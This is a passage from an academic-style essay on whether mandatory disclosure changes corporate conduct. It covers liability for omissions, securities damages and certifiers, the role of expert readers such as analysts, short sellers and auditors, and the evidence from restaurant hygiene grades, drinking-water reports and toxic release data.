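|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $5m | $2m | $2.5m | Discloses |
| 5% | 40% | $5m | $8m | $2.5m | Hides |
| 20% | 10% | $5m | $2m | $10m | Discloses |
| 20% | 40% | $5m | $8m | $10m | Fixes |

The firm fixes the hazard only if *C* is smaller than both *S* and *pL*. If only 10% of customers respond, raising *p* from 5% to 20% changes nothing, because the firm can still avoid liability by publishing a warning that few people act on. If nobody responds, disclosure costs the firm nothing, so no award for omissions will make it fix the product.

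Having more responsive readers can also lead a firm to hide a hazard. When *p* is 5%, raising their share from 10% to 40% makes the firm switch from disclosing the hazard to concealing it, because disclosure now costs the firm more and the penalty for concealment hasn't changed.

Raising *L* has the same effect as raising *p* as long as the firm can pay. At *p* = 5%, an award of $200 million would bring the expected cost of hiding to $10 million, just as a 20% chance of paying $50 million does. But a firm with only $30 million can't lose more than that, so its expected cost stays at $1.5 million whatever the court awards. Raising *p* to 20% would increase that cost to $6 million, and if 40% of its customers are responsive, the firm will fix the hazard. Better detection therefore deters a poorly capitalised firm more than larger damages do.

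The *Macquarie* rule lowers *p*. If private suits over pure omissions accounted for 15 of the 20 percentage points in the last row, removing them would reduce *p* to 5%, and the firm would hide the hazard instead of fixing it. The duty to disclose and the number of readers would not change.

Liability for the harm itself can also change the result. If injured customers will recover an average of $4 million whether or not the firm disclosed the hazard, both hiding and disclosing cost the firm more. With *p* at 20% and only 10% of customers responsive, disclosing now costs $6 million, so the firm prefers the $5 million repair. But if a published warning defeats the customers' claims, the cost of disclosing falls back to $2 million and the hazard remains. This is one reason suits over product warnings need separate treatment.

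The example assumes that managers already know about the hazard. When they don't, a duty to investigate can do some good even if *S* is small, as Sale suggests, because some hazards are cheap to fix and remain only because nobody has looked for them. Investors, employees, insurers and regulators, as well as customers, can react to a disclosure in ways that make it expensive for the company.

### Whether heavier penalties bring more disclosure

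In the example, higher expected damages never make the firm more likely to hide the hazard, but in a share market they can encourage concealment, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent company's shares. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye (2017) models this effect in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*.

In Dye's model, a seller may or may not have a private estimate of what his asset is worth. If he has one, the law requires him to disclose it. But he can stay silent, and buyers cannot tell whether he is withholding an estimate or has none. If he withheld one, an investigator catches him after the sale with probability *q*, and he must then pay β times the amount by which the buyer overpaid.

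Damages for nondisclosure can make a seller less likely to disclose. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, and the seller knows its exact value half the time. Without damages, buyers will pay a silent seller about $41, so a seller who knows that his asset is worth $43 discloses it. If expected damages, *q*β, equal half the overpayment, buyers will pay a silent seller about $45 because they expect to recover some of the money. The seller with the $43 asset then stays silent, since he receives $45 and expects to pay back about $1.

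The paradox holds only when expected damages are smaller than the overpayment (*q*β < 1). If they are larger, hiding bad news loses money. Expected damages are often smaller in real cases, since defrauded investors usually recover only a fraction of their losses and many omissions are never discovered. In these cases, better detection has the same perverse effect as higher damages, because buyers pay more when they are more likely to be compensated.

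Higher damages can reduce disclosure and still improve the seller's conduct. In a 2015 draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye lets the seller spend money on improving the asset before he receives the estimate. Higher damages make him disclose less often, but they also lead him to spend more on improving the asset, because a better asset is less likely to produce news he would want to hide.

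That result seems to depend on the seller paying the damages himself. In an earlier model, from *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013), the company pays, so the cost falls on whoever owns its shares when the truth comes out. The effect of higher damages then depends on the fraction of shares that investors buy while the company is silent, and on legal costs. If investors buy 60% of the shares in that period and legal costs add 20% to the damages, the product is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Higher damages reduce disclosure when this product is below 1. If investors buy 90%, the product is 1.08, and higher damages increase disclosure because the payouts cost buyers more as owners than they gain as claimants. Investment falls whenever disclosure falls in this model, so higher damages can reduce both.

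Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, argue that Dye's paradox may disappear when the model includes time. In their model, managers receive private news at random moments between compulsory reports. The longer managers stay silent, the more investors suspect bad news and the further the share price falls. Higher damages may lead managers to switch from disclosing only good news to disclosing everything. A higher materiality threshold, which excuses smaller omissions, makes them switch sooner. But this works only for certain combinations of damages and threshold, and one of the favourable ranges requires both to be moderate.

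Damages can do more harm than good even if they increase disclosure. Choi and Spier (2026), in *Liability for non-disclosure in IPOs*, study companies selling shares to the public for the first time. In their model, liability stops some companies from hiding bad news and raising money that would be better spent elsewhere. But because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive, the best award is either zero or the smallest one that completely deters companies from hiding bad news.

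Heavier penalties, then, do not always increase disclosure, even in theory. The models' predictions differ mainly because of their assumptions about who pays and how investors react to silence. Choosing between the models requires evidence from actual changes in liability.

### Whose money pays

Damages in a typical securities suit come from the company, and therefore from its shareholders. Dye illustrates the problem with a company that has 100 shares, each worth $30, but hides bad news, so the shares trade at $50. Investors buy 25 shares at that price. When the truth comes out, the company pays them $12 a share, which is 60% of their $20 overpayment. The payments total $300 and reduce the value of every share from $30 to $27.

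An investor who bought at $50 ends up with $39, including her compensation. An investor who held his shares throughout loses another $3, though he had no part in the deception. Anyone who sold at $50 keeps the extra $20, and the managers who hid the news may pay nothing. In *Disasters and Disclosures*, Langevoort (2019) calls shareholders who bought before the deception "double losers" because they bear both the fall in value and the cost of the lawsuit.

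Fox adds that someone who trades regularly is as likely to have sold at an inflated price as to have bought at one. These gains and losses should largely cancel out over many companies and years, so the case for such suits as compensation is weak. Fox still thinks misstatements do serious harm because they make managers less accountable and shares harder to trade, but compensating one group of shareholders with another group's money does not repair that harm.

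A circular payment could still deter misconduct if it hurt the person who decides what to disclose. Insurance makes this less likely. The firm in the last row of the table ought to fix its hazard. If its chief executive receives 1% of profits as a bonus, fixing the hazard costs her $50,000 and disclosing it costs her $80,000. Hiding it costs her nothing if the company or its insurer pays any damages after she has collected her bonus. She therefore hides it, although the company would be better off with the repair. She may still fear for her job and reputation, but only if the truth emerges while she is still employed.

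Scholars disagree about how much deterrence remains. Langevoort cites Coffee, who argued in 2006 that securities class actions deter fraud poorly, and James Spindler, who replied in 2017 that the suits compensate defrauded buyers adequately and give investors a reason to take precautions. Spindler's argument depends on shareholders being able to influence managers before the fraud, which is more plausible for a fund that owns 10% of the company than for someone with fifty shares.

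### Suits that follow disasters

Investors seldom sue over an omission unless it costs them money. They usually sue after an explosion, a failed product or a criminal investigation is followed by a sharp fall in the share price. Lawyers then search the company's past statements for anything that concealed the risk. They have a reason to look as far back as possible, because only people who bought shares after the deception began can recover damages, and an earlier start means more plaintiffs.

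In the example, *p* is therefore closer to the chance of a disaster followed by a successful lawsuit than to the chance that someone notices an omission. Two firms can hide the same danger, and only the one that has a disaster and loses in court will pay. Firms still have an incentive to fix the danger, because doing so reduces their chance of being sued. That link may even be an advantage if the goal is to change conduct. But the incentive works badly for rare catastrophes, because a manager can reasonably expect to have retired before one happens.

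Companies also have no clear duty to disclose serious risks before a disaster. Langevoort complains that SEC rules require such disclosure only sometimes, and that courts have reduced the remaining cases to "wordplay" about whether a company said enough to raise the subject of a particular risk. He compares two cases about the Fundão dam in Brazil, which held back toxic mining waste and collapsed in November 2015. Its owners, Vale and BHP Billiton, had both made positive statements about safety, and investors in both companies accused them of knowing the dam was in danger.

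The statements were similarly vague. Vale had said it sought "nothing less than zero harm", while BHP had said that the health and safety of its people must come first. Within a few months, two judges in the same federal court in New York reached opposite conclusions. One dismissed Vale's words as puffery, too general to mislead a reasonable investor. The other thought that BHP's statements could have misled investors, and that BHP had stressed safety so often it must have known they cared about it.

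A mining company can wrongly conclude from this that it should remove the sentence about safety rather than strengthen a dam. Removing the sentence is cheaper, and since *Macquarie* it has also offered better protection against private suits. Langevoort thinks judges could do better by considering how investors actually interpret managers' words, but he also asks whether the duty to disclose needs rebuilding. Clearer required items would help, but only if someone could punish a company for omitting them.

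### Moving liability to a certifier

Fox accepts much of the criticism and would change who pays. A company that is not selling securities would owe investors nothing for misstatements in its reports, which would end most of the circular payments. An investment bank or another well-funded firm with financial expertise would have to sign the company's annual filing. If the filing contained a material misstatement and the signer had not investigated properly, it would pay the company limited damages.

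Directors and officers would face similar liability, with a cap linked to their pay, and the company could not insure or reimburse them. This could change the chief executive's decision even without an enormous award. If she faced a 20% chance of paying $400,000 herself, hiding the hazard would cost her $80,000 on average, so her cheapest choice would be to fix it and lose $50,000.

Companies would remain liable to buyers when they sell securities publicly, because selling gives them an extra reason to inflate the price. But Fox would drop the underwriters' liability, because large companies can now sell shares so quickly that underwriters have little time to investigate. An annual certifier could do that work before any sale or disaster.

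The proposal deals with circularity and insurance better than with omissions about physical danger. A certifier would still be unlikely to pay unless somebody discovered the misstatement, and a hidden hazard may again go undiscovered until there is an accident. An investment bank is also well placed to question a profit figure, but it would have to hire an engineer to judge whether a dam is safe.

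## The view that disclosure works through expert readers

Fox's certifier would be a specialist who reads a company's report before investors do and is liable for missing something. Other legal scholars think specialists are the proper audience for the whole report. If they are right, it matters little that so few people read the average annual report, as long as those readers understand it and can act on what they find.

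### How a few readers move a price

In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, Gilson and Kraakman (1984) tried to explain why share prices respond so quickly to news that most traders have never seen. They identified four ways a fact can reach the price. Suppose a company's largest factory burns down. If everyone has watched the fire on television, every trade reflects it at once. If the company mentions the fire only in a footnote to a public filing, professionals who read footnotes will trade on it, and the price adjusts almost as fast. If only a few insiders know, the price adjusts more slowly, as other traders may notice unusual selling and guess that something is wrong. If nobody has the full facts, the price may combine many people's partial guesses, slowly and imperfectly.

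This mechanism depends on how many traders know a fact, which depends on how hard it is to find, check and interpret. A disclosure duty makes this easier because any professional can then look up something that only insiders knew before.

In *The Essential Role of Securities Regulation*, Goshen and Parchomovsky (2006) build a theory of the whole field on these professionals, whom they call information traders. They deny that securities regulation is a consumer protection law. Like Easterbrook and Fischel, they think the professionals' work protects ordinary investors through the market price, and they point out that this work also makes shares easier to sell.

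Suppose a fund could make $60,000 by discovering that a company's shares are overpriced, but would have to spend $40,000 finding the facts and $30,000 checking them. The fund won't do the research, because it would lose money. A compulsory report that halves the cost of finding the facts would make the research worthwhile, and so would a law against false statements that halves the cost of checking them. But if insiders had already traded on the news and left the fund only $30,000 to make, even both measures together would not be enough. Goshen and Parchomovsky therefore also want strict limits on insider trading.

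Liability matters in this theory because it lets investors trust information with less checking. Goshen and Parchomovsky would in principle hold companies liable for careless misstatements as well as fraud. They also explain why Grossman's argument from silence fails once a company has sold its shares. Investors then trade with each other, and the seller knows no more than the buyer. The managers have the missing facts but aren't selling anything, so a lower share price doesn't reliably make them disclose those facts.

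Goshen and Parchomovsky reject Mahoney's preference for disclosure aimed at self-dealing. They argue that judges can recognise a crooked contract but rarely second-guess a bad investment, whereas analysts can judge the investment and affect the share price. This is a good reason to give analysts more than a list of insiders' deals. But the extra information gives analysts no reason to care about a danger to people who own no shares, unless they expect the company to pay for it eventually.

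### What different experts can do

Some experts trade on what they read or help others to trade. They include analysts, fund managers and short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Other experts, such as doctors, advise people on their choices. American law generally lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, and a maker whose warnings worry enough doctors loses sales even if no patient reads the leaflet. Traders and advisers are both part of the information channel, because the company is hurt by somebody acting on the facts.

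A gatekeeper, such as an auditor or an underwriter, can withhold an approval that the company needs. A gatekeeper that refuses may lose the client, so it needs a strong reason to do so. The main reason is usually its own liability, as with an underwriter that has to prove it investigated. Gatekeepers therefore mostly extend the liability channel to people outside the company.

Journalists, campaign groups and plaintiffs' lawyers can expose a company or sue it, so disclosure can work through them both by informing the public and by creating liability. A newspaper story about a dangerous heater can drive customers away and give a lawyer the basis for a claim.

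### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed weak cases, including any that a judge had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which ended without a verdict. They read about 800 news articles on each to find who had started the chain of events that brought it to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

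The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. The table covers the other 152, and its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
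| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Analysts, short sellers and the media exposed about 41% of these frauds, mostly working from outside the company. This is fairly good support for the expert-reader view, though some of the evidence is weak. A short seller was openly identified in only five cases. Dyck and colleagues attributed the other 17 to short sellers because bets against the company had risen unusually high in the preceding months. They also acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

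Employees exposed the most frauds, and they usually learned of them at work, not from a disclosure. Law firms exposed very few. Lawyers who search old reports are important to the liability view, but they nearly always start after someone else has found the problem. Although their lawsuits may still punish the company and deter others, the chance that a company pays for an omission depends heavily on employees, journalists and traders finding it first.

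The count covers only exposed frauds, so it can't measure how many frauds analysts and auditors deter. To estimate that, one would have to compare companies that lost an analyst for unrelated reasons, such as her brokerage closing or merging, with similar companies that kept theirs.

Money clearly encourages employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the American government can collect between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where companies do a lot of business with the government, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Without such a reward, employees seem to lose more than they gain by speaking up. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

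Journalists did better. Within a year, 18% of those who had broken a fraud story had moved to a better job and none to a worse one. Among comparable colleagues, 10% had moved up and 12% down. There were only 17 such journalists, so the true difference could easily be smaller. But their reward grows with the size of the scandal, which may be why the media's share is much larger in the weighted column.

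### Why gatekeepers stay quiet

Auditors have much better access than journalists or short sellers, yet they exposed fewer frauds than either. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when someone else outside management exposed it. The auditors who exposed fraud also did not win significantly more new clients.

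Suppose a client is worth $1 million in future profit to its auditor. If exposing a fraud raises the chance of losing that client by 35 percentage points, it costs the auditor $350,000 on average. An auditor who would lose nothing by staying silent would therefore not expose the fraud. But if silence carries a 5% chance of having to pay investors $10 million, its expected cost is $500,000, and the auditor is better off exposing the fraud.

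The record after the Enron and WorldCom scandals fits this reasoning. A new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. But Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed, which must have frightened the other firms, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had taken the choice of auditor away from managers. Auditors exposed only 16 of the frauds in the whole study, too few to separate the effects of these changes.

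Gilson and Kraakman originally expected auditors, banks and law firms to protect their reputations by refusing to vouch for dishonest companies. Twenty years later, they wrote "we confess error" about how well these firms had done the job. They had also trusted analysts at investment banks too much. A bank wanted fees from the companies its analysts covered, so it could care more about its standing with those companies than with the investors who read the research.

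Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, face a similar conflict because the borrower usually pays for the rating. In theory they should notice trouble early, but Dyck and colleagues' list of those who exposed frauds does not include them.

Even independent gatekeepers would have limited access to a company's information. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who described an audit as a check on financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". An auditor can ask for more than an outside analyst can, but will still have trouble finding what the company has kept out of its records.

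### Experts who miss what is in the report

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, found that professionals often overlook information companies have already published. They compared American companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's reports from a year earlier.

One of their four measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, for a score of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two words out of eight with the first sentence, for a score of 0.25.

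Cohen and colleagues then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and selling short those whose reports had changed most. After allowing for standard measures of risk, the profit was between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. When they looked only at changes in the risk section, the profit rose to 1.88% a month. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, but did move later, when the bad news emerged in some other way.

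The medical company Baxter published its 2009 report on February 23, 2010. The report mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 71% more often than the previous year's report, and the company's Colleague infusion pump 182% more often. The share price barely moved for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on infusion pumps and, soon afterwards, that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

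Analysts' earnings forecasts missed these signals too, seemingly because few people compare one year's text with the last. Financial tables print last year's figure beside this year's, but nobody lays out the text that way. Later price movements were smaller when a larger share of the people who downloaded a report also downloaded the previous one. Investors may not be able to earn these profits today, since, as Gilson and Kraakman note, some patterns of this kind shrink or disappear after researchers publish them.

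The study also bears on the liability view. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that lawsuits may be part of the reason, because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. If so, companies added the warnings because of liability, and the readers who were supposed to act on them didn't notice. Cohen and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, and companies may simply have more reason to rewrite a report when something has gone wrong.

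A fund that notices bad news about a company can't profit from it if the fund doesn't own the shares and can't sell them short. Gilson and Kraakman cite an SEC report showing that only about 43% of mutual funds had permission to sell short, and that about 2.5% of registered investment companies did so in the six months to April 2003. Short-selling limits probably didn't keep prices up in *Lazy Prices*, however, because the companies with the most changes were fairly large and their shares were cheap to borrow.

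### Companies that write for machines

Software can compare two long reports in seconds, so it should catch what tired analysts miss. Programs made 78% of all downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly filings in 2016, up from 39% in 2003, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Companies have adapted to these readers. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies expecting more machine downloads wrote filings that were easier for software to process. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Traders also reacted faster to filings with many machine downloads, so part of the effect was that prices reflected information sooner.

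Companies also managed the tone of their disclosures. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and many trading programs adopted it. Companies with many machine readers then began to avoid the words on that list, but not the negative words in an older, general-purpose dictionary. Better business results are unlikely to explain the change, because good news should have reduced both kinds of negative word.

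If a program scores a company's disclosures by counting negative words, the company can improve its score by replacing those words, even if the facts they describe haven't improved. Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage this. In a later summary of the research, Cao reports that the tendency to avoid negative words was stronger among companies with less litigation risk. Liability may therefore protect expert readers from being misled by a company's choice of words, even when no reader sues.

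### What an expert reader needs

An expert will examine a report only if it is worth her while. Let *c* be the cost of examining it, *q* the chance that she finds a hidden problem, *g* what she gains by acting on it and *l* what she loses by doing so. She examines the report if

*q*(*g* − *l*) > *c*.

Suppose a fund must spend $30,000 to examine a company's report and risks nothing else. It has a 10% chance of finding a problem, from which it would make $500,000 by selling the shares short. The expected gain is $50,000, so the fund examines the report. If the company leaves out important facts that the fund can't get elsewhere, the chance may fall to 4% and the expected gain to $20,000, so the fund stops examining the reports. A standard format that makes companies easy to compare might lead it to resume by cutting the cost to $15,000.

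Better access and a better format don't help a reader who isn't independent. If an analyst's employer would lose $600,000 in fees by publishing what she found, *g* − *l* is negative, and the employer prefers that she find nothing. Making problems easier to find only gives the employer a stronger reason to keep her from looking.

An expert may read disclosures for reasons other than money, as when a journalist wants a better job or a campaign group wants cleaner water. But traders look for profit, and Gilson and Kraakman observe that small companies attract few analysts because there is little to earn from studying them. A danger to strangers may attract few readers for the same reason, unless someone pays people to look for it, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government.

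An expert who reads the report changes the company's conduct only if she can make leaving a hazard unrepaired cost the company more than repairing it. An engineer may understand the hazard better than any of the company's investors, but she can't do this unless she can withhold an approval or influence buyers, investors, journalists or lawyers.

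## Does disclosure change conduct when omissions carry little liability? Restaurants, water and pollution

Diners and water customers are rarely experts, and they can hardly ever sue over a fact missing from a notice. If disclosure to them still improves conduct, fear of lawsuits over the notice is unlikely to be the reason. Officials can usually penalise a firm that posts or files nothing, but in the cases below that penalty is small compared with other things a firm might fear, such as losing customers.

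### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast three nights of hidden-camera footage from dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's governing board voted unanimously to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors had been visiting the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the results before they sat down. Inspectors decided the grades, so owners could not choose the wording or leave anything out.

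Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, confidential sales-tax data and hospital admissions from the years before and after the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie estimate that they cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%.

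The revenue figures are unusually direct evidence that readers acted on a disclosure. The higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may round up. Jin and Leslie's argument that hygiene really improved therefore depends heavily on the hospital admissions.

Some of the county's 88 cities took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, inspectors there issued cards but owners could choose whether to display them. Hygiene improved nearly as much as where display was compulsory. That may mean a standard card is enough without compulsory display, as Grossman's argument from silence would suggest, or that owners expected display to become compulsory soon. In Maricopa County, where display was voluntary, violations per inspection fell only slightly, according to The Regulatory Review.

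### The disputed fall in food poisoning

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three researchers had also relied on that finding when they planned a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. They found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so erratically that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, so they re-examined the Los Angeles data to see why a fall had shown up there.

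They found that southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before grading began. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch appear to have been the main cause. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene, and cases were already falling when restaurants first posted grades. Jin and Leslie used hospital data that began in 1995, after the worst of the outbreak, and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had largely missed. The decline in southern cases as the outbreak ended could therefore be mistaken for an effect of grading in Los Angeles.

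Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants. Reported salmonella cases there fell from 24.8 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.0 in 1999, while in Los Angeles they fell from 25.2 to 11.8. In 1998, the first year of grading, cases fell by 41% in Orange County and 20% in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of southern California, as though restaurant grades had been introduced there in 1998. No county there had changed its grading policy, yet the estimated fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness was 24% to 27%, the same range as for Los Angeles.

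The model also had a statistical fault. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, to remove the effects of anything that changed hospital admissions generally. But their model allowed for separate trends in food-borne illness and other disorders in Los Angeles, while it assumed a single shared trend in the comparison area. The table shows how this affected the results when the comparison area is the rest of southern California. Its figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions after grading began, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

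| Model and illness | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, food-borne | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Original model, other digestive | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Corrected model, food-borne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Corrected model, other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect of grading is the gap for food-borne illness minus the gap for other disorders. Allowing for rounding, this is −0.28 in the original model, a fall of about 24%, and 0.02 in the corrected model. Food-borne admissions had fallen just as fast in the comparison area, but the original model averaged that fall with a rise in other disorders and so did not account for most of it.

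If the comparison area is all of California, correcting the fault shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Jin and Leslie had left out campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning. When Ho and colleagues count it too, the effect becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, under the same title, that admissions still fell relative to central and northern California. They found no significant fall relative to the rest of the south, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think such a spillover is implausible because southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline there began in 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit all the restaurants in Los Angeles,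 but in the original model the full effect appears across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho add that Jin and Leslie now trust the corrected model's results more.

The critics are more convincing about the outbreak, but their estimates do not rule out an effect of grading. With southern California as the comparison, the corrected estimate for compulsory grades in 1995–1999 is zero with a standard error of 0.10, so a fall of up to about 18% is within the usual margin of error. In an earlier draft, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They also did not re-examine the figures on revenue or inspection scores, so their criticism does not affect the evidence that diners responded.

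A restaurant grade is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Where nearly every restaurant has an A, most can't improve their grade by getting cleaner, so Craswell's ∂*r*/∂*s* is close to zero.

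Evidence from San Francisco doesn't depend on hospital records. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A warning on the pages of the worst restaurants cut those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second. That last result comes closer to showing a change in conduct, although it still relies on the inspectors' judgement.

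### Water suppliers whose customers cannot leave

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act made every American community water supplier produce an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. The limits on contaminants already existed, and suppliers had been reporting breaches to regulators for years. Suppliers with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and larger ones must mail it to customers. A supplier that sends no report commits a procedural violation. A household that gets a bad report usually can't switch to another supplier.

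Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 suppliers across the country between 1990 and 2001. They matched suppliers just above or well above the threshold for each duty with similar suppliers below it. Having to publish a report reduced health-based violations by roughly a third, or about 0.039 per supplier per year from an average of 0.119. The effect lasted for all four years they could study. But mailing, which had seemed effective in Massachusetts, had no significant effect of its own in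 the main national comparison.

The timing counts against any explanation that requires customers to read the reports. Violations were already lower in 1998, before any customer could have complained about a report. The first reports, which covered that year, did not come out until 1999, and the Code of Massachusetts Regulations gave suppliers in the state until October 19 to issue them. Managers may have cut violations in 1998 because they knew customers would soon see the figures.

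Baker and colleagues doubt that suppliers feared losing sales, because people drink so little of the water they buy that a complete switch to bottled water would reduce household demand by only about 3%. Customer pressure on local politicians also seems an unlikely explanation, since one would expect more of it in richer or better-educated areas, and the effect was much the same everywhere. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that operators learned to run their systems better. Operators already knew about the violations, since they were reporting them, but a public report may have made somebody senior ask how to prevent them.

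This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from embarrassment. A manager in a poor county may dislike publishing a violation as much as one in a rich county. The researchers had only county-level data, which may hide differences between the customers of individual suppliers. The managers were probably not responding to a public that had studied the reports closely. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports* assessed 268 reports and found that suppliers of every size scored poorly.

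The estimate has weaknesses. Among suppliers with fewer than 10,000 customers, which most resemble the comparison group, the effect disappears once the model controls more flexibly for size. Federal auditors also estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-based violations to the national database. Suppliers can also reduce their recorded violations by choosing samples strategically, and earlier research found suppliers doing so.

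Suppliers might also have added more disinfectant, which kills bacteria that make people ill quickly but creates chemical by-products that may cause cancer years later. Baker and colleagues found no rise in by-product violations, but such violations were rare, and regulators limited only one main group of by-products at the time.

### Toxic releases and self-reported figures

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires factories that make or use listed chemicals in large quantities to report each year how much of each chemical they release. The government can fine a plant that doesn't file, but a plant that reports its releases accurately does not break the reporting law, however large they are. Before the first reports came out, some large companies promised to cut pollution by as much as 90%, according to The Regulatory Review.

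James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) is an event study of the first public release of Toxics Release Inventory figures, in June 1989. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day, after allowing for general market movements. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with larger toxic releases. Investors therefore learned something from the figures and reacted without anyone having to prove a misstatement.

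In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most when the figures became public. These companies later cut their reported emissions more than others in the same industries.

That is what we would expect if disclosure works by informing readers, but investors may have been thinking about liability for the pollution itself. A company that reports large releases may face clean-up orders, stricter regulation or claims from neighbours, and its shares should fall if the report makes those costs seem more likely. The companies that surprised investors most may also have been able to cut emissions most cheaply.

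The more basic problem is that the plants estimate their own releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the plants' reports with readings from government air monitors. When plants reported large drops in a chemical, the monitors did not always show a matching drop. They also checked both sets of figures against Benford's law, a pattern found in many kinds of measurement, in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings followed the pattern but the plants' figures did not. That suggests the estimates were careless or dishonest, though it cannot show which plants were at fault.

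Reporting thresholds can make pollution appear to fall more than it does, even when every reported figure is accurate. A manufacturer has to report most chemicals only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of them a year. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 5,200. If it cuts processing to 24,000 pounds and still releases a fifth of the solvent, its releases fall to 4,800 pounds, but it no longer has to report them. Its recorded releases drop to zero, although its actual releases have fallen by only about 8%. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) estimated that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts.

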